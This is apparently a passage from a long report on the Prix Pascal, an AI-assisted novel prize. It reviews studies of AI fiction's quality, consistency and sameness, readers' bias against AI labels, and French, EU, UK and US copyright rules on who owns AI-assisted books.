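These results may not apply directly to the Prix Pascal. The human writers were imitating other authors, and a talented novelist may write better in her own style than in Rushdie's. The fine-tuned models had also trained on an author's complete works, while the writers' instructions contained 20 excerpts. Both the writers and the models were told what should happen in the passage, so the study measured how well they wrote it, not how well they could come up with ideas. The models did best when they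 copied a known author, which is nearly the opposite of what the manifesto calls for.

The three models date from 2024, so they were more than two years old when the Prix Pascal opened. A current model may well do better from a prompt alone. No one seems to have run an equally careful test yet with expert readers and the models of late 2026.

### Keeping a story straight for 50,000 words

A 450-word passage is less than a hundredth of the length of a Prix Pascal manuscript. Good sentences are nearly enough for a passage, but the later chapters of a novel also have to be consistent with the earlier ones and build on them. If a woman sells her father's watch on page 20, she can't look at it on page 110 unless she has got it back, and what she learns in chapter 3 should affect what she does in chapter 12.

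Models can produce text as long as a novel. Russell and colleagues report that the AI detector Pangram flagged nearly 20 per cent of a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon as largely AI-generated. That figure does not show whether the novels are coherent.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, measured how often models contradict themselves. They wrote 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, gave them to a range of models, and had another model, o4-mini, look for contradictions and quote the conflicting lines. The last column below is a simple projection of their results to the length of a Prix Pascal entry.

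| Model | Contradictions per 10,000 words | In 50,000 words, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 3.6 |

These numbers are low, and an editor could fix two or three such mistakes in an afternoon. Human novelists make them too. In the first edition of *Don Quixote*, Sancho Panza's donkey is stolen, and then he is riding it again with no explanation.

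The true error rates are probably higher, because o4-mini counts only the errors it detects, and contradictions between distant chapters are easy to miss. The number of errors rose roughly in proportion to length, but the stories were short, so nobody knows whether the same is true of texts as long as 50,000 words. Most errors concerned factual details and the order of events, and they tended to occur around the middle of a story.

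Most models contradicted themselves more when they invented a story from a minimal premise than when they were given an outline, an opening or a fixed ending. An entrant who plans the book in detail should therefore get a more consistent one. Elaborate systems of agents didn't automatically help. The two that Li and colleagues tested had 0.674 and 1.033 contradictions per 10,000 words, well above the best single models, though the systems may have used weaker models.

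Research on newer models is thin because long stories are expensive to generate and check. *ConWriter* (2026) uses the same test on Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano, but with only 20 stories. GPT-5.4-nano is also a small, cheap model, far weaker than the best ones available to entrants this autumn. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) comes closer to book length, with stories of up to 100 pages. Two small models counted editorial faults and scored the stories. The researchers read samples without knowing which system had written them and generally agreed with the models' verdicts. But the study compares AI systems with one another, so it can't show how any of them would compare with a published novelist.

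Consistency is also the easiest quality to measure, and a book without contradictions can still be dull. Readers may accept tidy plots and explained themes in a fifteen-page AI story but find them tiresome over 150 pages. Each model also has its own storytelling habits. The classifier that Russell and colleagues built used only narrative choices to identify which of six sources (five models and the human writers) had written a story. It scored 68.4 out of 100, compared with about 17 for guessing.

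The best evidence on how readers respond to AI prose over many pages comes from translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers compared human and AI translations of the same 8,000-word excerpts from Japanese, Polish and French books. They preferred the human translations, though they had trouble telling which was which. The plot and characters were the same in both, so the difference lay in the language. General readers had leaned towards the AI text in 450-word passages, so smooth prose may please readers for a page but lose its appeal after 30. This is a guess, because translating a novel isn't the same as writing one, and avid readers may simply be harder to please.

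Repetition should also become more obvious as a book gets longer. Models often reuse the same character names, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) is about measuring and reducing this repetition. An author can change a name throughout a manuscript in a few seconds, but would need weeks to fix forty chapters that all end on a quiet moment of realisation.

### Do AI books resemble one another?

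In an experiment published by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in 2024, about 300 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, and others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or up to five. Readers rated the stories by people with access to five ideas about 8 per cent more novel than those by people who worked alone. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another, by roughly a tenth on the researchers' measure.

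The least creative writers gained the most from AI, while the most creative gained almost nothing. For a prize, this difference matters more than the average gain, because a jury is looking for the best book. If AI mainly raises weak entries to a decent standard, the jury will receive more competent manuscripts, but the winner will be no better.

Later work found similarities between models as well as between writers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Switching from ChatGPT to Claude wouldn't do much to help an entrant avoid this sameness.

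*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), however, compares AI-generated fiction with human fiction in several genres and finds that the AI texts were generally less alike than the human ones. The AI texts that imitated prize-nominated novels varied the most, and the researchers had generated these with complex prompts, each containing an individual biography. Among the human texts, prize-nominated novels resembled one another more than romances or bestsellers did.

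The findings conflict less than they appear to, because Jiang and colleagues asked every model the same question and got similar answers, while the simulation gave the model a different starting point each time and the texts varied more. A measure of overall similarity may also miss the similarities that annoy readers, since two novels can differ in setting, subject and vocabulary and still share the same tidy ending.

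The Prix Pascal's seed could therefore help with novelty, if entrants write it themselves. An entrant who starts from her grandmother's account of a flood gives the model material that no other entrant has, while one who asks a model for an original idea about climate change will probably get an idea that many other people have been given. A juror who reads only one such manuscript may find it fresh, because the similarity shows only after reading several. If the jurors divide the manuscripts to save time, they are less likely to notice it.

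### When readers know that a machine wrote it

These tests were all blind, but everyone will know that the winner of the Prix Pascal used AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues say their study can't show whether readers would have the same preferences if they knew which texts were written with AI.

Other experiments suggest that an AI label lowers ratings somewhat. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. They told half their readers that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. Readers who thought AI had written the story rated it lower, but were just as willing to give up time and money to read the ending. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing and found that an AI label cut ratings by about 6 per cent on average. Their attempts to remove this penalty mostly failed.

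Every entry for the Prix Pascal is labelled as written with AI, so a penalty for the label shouldn't change who wins. But the technical files could still bias the result, because a juror who reads that a model drafted all 30 chapters of one book may mark it down compared with a book in which the model drafted three, even if the first is better. The jurors could avoid most of this bias by scoring the manuscripts before they open the files, and using the files only for the criterion on new methods.

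The AI label will matter more to the winner once the book is on sale. Abel and Johnson's readers had already started the story when they decided whether to continue, whereas bookshop customers have to decide before they start. If the prose is good, the penalty may fade after a few chapters, but the publisher first has to persuade people to buy a book they expect to like less.

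## Who counts as the author and who owns the winning book

A publisher that buys the winning book will print a person's name on the cover and pay that person for exclusive rights. The Prix Pascal's organisers think the author is the person who conceived the book, directed the model and decided what to keep. Dancey-Downs judges authorship by who wrote the sentences, and concludes that it was "a machine, not a person".

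They may both be partly right, because readers give literary credit for an achievement, while copyright lets someone stop other people from copying. French law gives the author that power regardless of the novel's quality. Gefen (2024), in *Machines à écrire*, asks whether only humans produce literature. Critics can leave that question open, but a publisher needs an answer before it signs a contract.

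### People who get credit for work they didn't carry out

Ghostwriting is the obvious comparison. Auguste Maquet worked out plots and drafted chapters for Alexandre Dumas, including for *The Three Musketeers*. Maquet later sued, and in 1858 a Paris court awarded him money but refused to recognise him as co-author. Dumas rewrote Maquet's drafts roughly line by line, so he is a good precedent for an entrant who does the same with a model's drafts, but a poor one for an entrant who leaves them unchanged. Readers who learn that a ghostwriter wrote every word of a celebrity's memoir usually stop thinking of the celebrity as a writer. French law today treats ghostwriters as authors, who can sign away the royalties but not the right to claim the work.

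The role the organisers describe is closer to a film director's. A director may not act, operate the camera or write a line, yet critics credit her with the film because she directed the work and decided what to keep. An entrant who sends a chapter back eight times with notes does something similar. But French law presumes that a film has several authors, including the people who wrote the screenplay and the dialogue. By that standard, an entrant who did the director's job while a model wrote all the dialogue is also claiming credit for the screenwriter's work.

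In conceptual art, the idea can matter much more than the making. Daniel Druet sculpted wax figures for the artist Maurizio Cattelan, including *Him*, a small kneeling Hitler that looks from behind like a schoolboy at prayer. Druet claimed to be the author, but a Paris court rejected his claim in 2022, mainly because he had sued Cattelan's gallery instead of Cattelan. The court also noted that Cattelan alone had given the instructions for staging the figures. The comparison fails for most novels because readers spend hours with the sentences, while a visitor can grasp *Him* in a few seconds.

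French courts have also sided with the person who did the work. Arthritis had crippled Auguste Renoir's hands by the time he took up sculpture seriously, so he directed a younger sculptor, Richard Guino, who modelled the figures. In 1973 France's highest civil court upheld Guino's status as co-author because he had worked with enough freedom to leave his own mark. A language model given a one-page outline makes many more of the detailed choices than Guino did, but it isn't a legal person, so it can't own a share of the rights as he could.

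One comparison is the Oulipo's S+7 method, which replaces every noun in a text with the seventh noun after it in a dictionary. Raymond Queneau applied it to La Fontaine's fable of the cicada and the ant and got "La Cimaise et la Fraction" (roughly "The Picture Rail and the Fraction"). A procedure, not another person, chose the new nouns, and Queneau still gets the credit. But because S+7 is a transparent rule, a reader can see exactly what Queneau decided, what the dictionary supplied and what La Fontaine wrote. Nobody can separate the contributions that way in a finished chapter by a model.

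These comparisons support the organisers' view when the person in charge made decisions that the audience can see in the work. French lawyers are moving towards a similar test.

### What French law asks for

French copyright covers an original form, meaning one that bears the imprint of its author's personality through free and creative choices. The author must be human, but the work's merit is irrelevant, and so is whether the author carried it out personally. The law therefore supports the organisers' position on execution. It gives less support to their position on conception, because copyright doesn't cover ideas. Anyone may write another book in which 400 villagers describe the same flood, however long the original author took to think of it.

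The organisers say in the Prix Pascal manifesto that French law has not settled who owns works written with AI. A conference transcript from France-Amériques (2025) also describes French law in November 2025 as offering no clear answer. Parliament has not settled the question since, and the Darcos bill concerns only the material used to train AI models. In 2023 a group of deputies proposed giving the rights in works made without direct human intervention to the writers whose works had made them possible. Their bill lapsed when President Macron dissolved the National Assembly in 2024.

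The fullest answer so far is an official report from July 2026, *Rapport de mission relatif au statut des productions de l'intelligence artificielle*, written for the council that advises the culture minister on copyright. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2026) think the existing definition of originality can handle AI without change. They distinguish "synthetic" content, which a system generates without significant human intervention, from "hybrid" content, in which a person keeps an active creative role. Synthetic content falls into the public domain as soon as it is generated, while hybrid content gets ordinary copyright if it is original.

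An author's originality can enter at any of three stages:

- before generation, through the conception, the settings and a detailed prompt
- during generation, through repeated direction of the tool
- afterwards, through selection, rewriting and placing the result in a larger whole

An entrant can count as the author by making creative choices at only one stage, provided that those choices show in the finished text. If she worked for a month on a prompt that left no trace in the book, that work doesn't count towards authorship. Signs that she left the creative decisions to the machine include giving generic instructions, asking for another version without saying what should change, and accepting the raw output.

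For borderline cases, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier ask whether the user was interchangeable. If anyone giving equally generic instructions would have got a text with much the same character, even if not an identical one, the text lacks the imprint of a personality.

This approach is sensible and fits the best version of the organisers' argument well. But it is only advice, and the report's opening pages state that the views in it are its authors' own. A judge could apply it strictly or generously, and two careful judges could easily disagree about how detailed a prompt must be before its effects "show" in a novel.

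### The European background

French courts have to follow the EU's Court of Justice on originality. On 4 December 2025, that court confirmed its existing criteria in *Mio* and *Konektra*, two joined cases about furniture, according to Lextenso (2026). Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier conclude from the ruling that there is a single standard for all works, so a court can't demand more originality of a book just because its author used AI.

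A court can't assume originality either. In *Evema v Someva*, which Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier call the first French application of the ruling, the judges held in April 2026 that nobody may presume that choices are creative. An attractive result doesn't prove creativity, and neither does the fact that the maker could have chosen differently. A literary jury's praise would therefore do little to help the winner prove originality in court.

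In its March 2026 resolution, *Le droit d'auteur et l'intelligence artificielle générative*, the European Parliament said that fully AI-generated content should remain outside copyright if it doesn't meet the usual criteria, and that its place in the public domain should be made clear. The resolution isn't binding, and it leaves the courts to decide on the hybrid books that the Prix Pascal hopes for.

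Since 1988, British law has treated the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for the creation of a computer-generated work as its author if it has no human author. Someone who typed a single prompt might therefore own the novel, which is much closer to what a careless reader of the manifesto might expect. The British government plans to repeal the rule.

### The American answer on prompts

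The US Copyright Office is stricter than Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output of current systems to make them its authors. It gave the example of a long prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The system supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand that nobody had asked for. The office compared repeatedly revising a prompt to rerolling dice. It also held that picking one output from several isn't in itself a creative act.

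People can still own what they add. The office accepts claims to a person's own text where it remains perceptible in the output, to creative changes, and to the selection and arrangement of generated material. In 2024, it registered Elisa Shupe's claim to the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the text in a novel she had produced with ChatGPT. She could object if someone reprinted the book, but she had no claim to the individual sentences.

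The best-known American court case has limited bearing on books written with AI. Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his computer system as its sole author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025 because American law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later, as DDG's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2026) reported. Thaler had named no human author, so the courts didn't have to decide how much human work is enough. Jason Allen's suit, filed in Colorado in 2024, raises that question. Allen says he used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture and then edited it, but the Copyright Office refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the generated parts.

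According to Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier, protection under the American approach depends on how much control a person has when the expression takes shape, so it shrinks as the machine's share grows. Under French law, a work either qualifies for protection or doesn't, depending on whether the finished work as a whole shows the author's personality.

### One entry, part by part

The table shows how both approaches would apply to a Prix Pascal entry. The answers are predictions, since no French court appears to have ruled on a book like this.

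| Part of the entry | Copyright in France, following Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier | Copyright in the United States, following the Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page seed that the entrant wrote | Probably, but not in its ideas | Probably, but not in its ideas |
| Long prompts that the entrant wrote | Probably, as texts | Probably, as texts |
| Raw chapter from a generic prompt | No | No |
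| Raw chapter after detailed direction | Possibly, if the direction shows | Probably not |
| Choice and order of generated passages | Probably, if the choices are creative | Yes, but only in the arrangement |
| Passages the entrant rewrote heavily | Yes | Yes, in what she added |
| The method in the technical file | No | No |

A one-word seed would be far too short for copyright. At the other extreme, an entrant who writes 60 pages of vivid instructions and accepts whatever the AI produces may have a stronger claim to copyright in the instructions than in the novel.

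An entrant might submit a 150-page memoir in which she wrote 30 pages herself, heavily rewrote 40 and left 80 as the model produced them. In the United States she would have to exclude the 80 pages from her copyright claim, and a rival could reuse their sentences. In France the whole memoir would probably count as her work, because her choices would be visible throughout its structure and in nearly half its pages. But infringement requires copying recognisable creative elements, so someone who copied only a few of the untouched pages might not be liable in France either.

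The model's maker is unlikely to claim the book. OpenAI's terms, for example, transfer to the user any rights the company has in the output. But if a page isn't protected by copyright, that transfer gives the user no right to stop others from copying it.

### The technical file as evidence

The prompts may well support Dancey-Downs's point about who wrote the sentences. They could also be the entrant's best defence in a French court, because the judge would ask who made the creative choices.

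French law presumes that the person named on a work is its author. According to Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier, a challenger would therefore first have to produce concrete signs that the text was made without any decisive human contribution. The claimant would then have to show that the creative choices visible in the text were hers. German judges have already reasoned this way. In December 2025 a Frankfurt court dismissed a challenge that rested only on an abstract probability of AI use, and in April 2026 the appeal court in Düsseldorf refused protection to a claimant who had said nothing about his creative choices.

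A challenge to a novelist's authorship is unlikely to get past the opening stage if the book shows no trace of AI. The winner of the Prix Pascal is easier to challenge, since everyone knows from the prize's name alone that a model contributed. That doesn't prove that the human contributed nothing decisive, though a technical file containing the line "Write a 150-page essay on drought" would come very close to proving it. It would help the author a great deal if the file showed that she rejected eleven openings, moved the narrator from Lyon to Niamey and explained why each time.

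In this kind of case, the text is the main evidence, and records of the process only support it. A judge could compare the file with the printed book. If the author told the model to remove every water metaphor from a book about a flood, and the printed book contains none, the judge could see her decision in the text. Drafts, file metadata and full prompt logs would strengthen the account. None of these records is compulsory, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries to make authors' rights depend on formalities.

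The file has one advantage over anything an author assembles after being sued, because she gave it to someone else before the dispute began. But she wrote it to win a prize, and it may be only half a page long, so she would be wise to keep everything else, including the versions she rejected.

The requirement to describe a reusable method could weaken an author's claim to her book. If other people can use the method to produce similar books, a lawyer for someone who pirated hers could argue that the user was interchangeable. The author could answer that her method was specific and her decisions within it were personal. That answer is stronger for a book she steered page by page than for one that an elaborate system of agents produced overnight, even though the jury might find the second method more original.

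### What a publisher would be buying

A publisher can sign an ordinary contract for the winning book if it is a protected work, but if the text is purely synthetic, the author has no exclusive rights to sell. Another publisher could publish the same text the next week at half the price, because the fixed-price law lets each publisher set the price of its own edition. A film producer could adapt the story without paying. The author would have no moral rights either, so a rival could cut the ending or add chapters.

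The original publisher would have little else to rely on. French law has a remedy against "parasitism", or unfairly exploiting value someone else has built up, but Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier think purely synthetic output lacks the individual economic value the remedy requires. Publishing first and having the prize's name on the cover would help. A human translator would have rights in an English translation even if nobody had any in the French original, though a competitor could commission another translation.

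Before signing, publishers can reduce the risk by asking for the complete technical file and the drafts, and by having the author rewrite the weakest generated chapters, which would probably improve the book too. If a publisher's own editor does most of that rewriting without a clear agreement, she may acquire a claim of her own. If the author self-published the book through Amazon's Kindle Unlimited programme, the publisher may also have to wait for a period of digital exclusivity to end.

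A publisher also has to consider other people's rights. A model can reproduce passages from a novel it was trained on, and the entrant may not recognise them. Good faith is no defence to a French civil claim for damages. Anyone can write in a general literary style, but copying recognisable expressive elements of one author's work may infringe copyright, so a book generated with a prompt asking for "the style of" a living novelist deserves a careful check.

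Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier also discuss a flat fee that anyone distributing synthetic content would pay into a fund for creators. They leave it as an idea for the future, since it would depend largely on distributors disclosing which content was synthetic. An openly AI-made prizewinner would be one of the easiest books to charge, while a publisher that hid its use of AI would pay nothing.

### Copying the book

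The law firm DWF (2026) notes that a French court will hear an infringement claim only from a copyright holder. If someone pirated the winning book, its publisher would therefore need a valid transfer of rights from the author to sue, and would have to defend the book's originality if the pirate disputed it.

Authorship may never become an issue in a case against an anonymous site offering the whole PDF, because the operator is unlikely to appear in court and argue about prompts. But a rival publisher with a good lawyer could ask the judge to order the organisers to hand over the technical file, then argue that it shows a machine making all the decisions. The winner's openness, which the organisers regard as a virtue, would have helped the rival find this evidence.

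### When a company enters

A start-up could enter a book under its own name, but it can't be the author, because French law reserves authorship for humans. An employee normally keeps the copyright in what she writes unless she assigns it in writing, so a company that had one employee direct the model would need a written assignment before it could sell the book.

Collective works, such as dictionaries, are an exception. Many people's contributions merge under the direction of a company, which publishes the result and holds the rights from the start. A book might qualify if a team of six each steered part of it. The exception would not cover a book that a company produced by letting an agent run for a weekend, because there would be no human creation for the company to own. For the same reason, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier reject a comparison with the American rule on works made for hire.

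French courts presume that a company suing a pirate holds the rights to a work it openly sells under its own name, unless an author comes forward. If someone challenged the work's originality, the company would still have to prove it, and would need to produce the people who made the creative choices.

### What entrants should look for in the rules

The Prix Pascal home page doesn't say who owns an entry or what rights the organisers take, and refers entrants to the full rules. The most important clause to check there is any transfer of rights. French law requires a transfer to list each right separately and to state its extent, purpose, territory and duration. A clause giving the organisers "all rights" in every manuscript would be legally weak, but a losing entrant might have to go to court to challenge it.

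Entrants should also check whether winning commits them to a publisher they haven't chosen, and find out who may read or publish the technical file. The organisers promise to ask before publishing the winning seed, which suggests that they consider the entrant the owner, but the promise doesn't cover the prompts. If they published the method, anyone could use it, and an author who hoped to write a second book the same way might prefer to keep it private.
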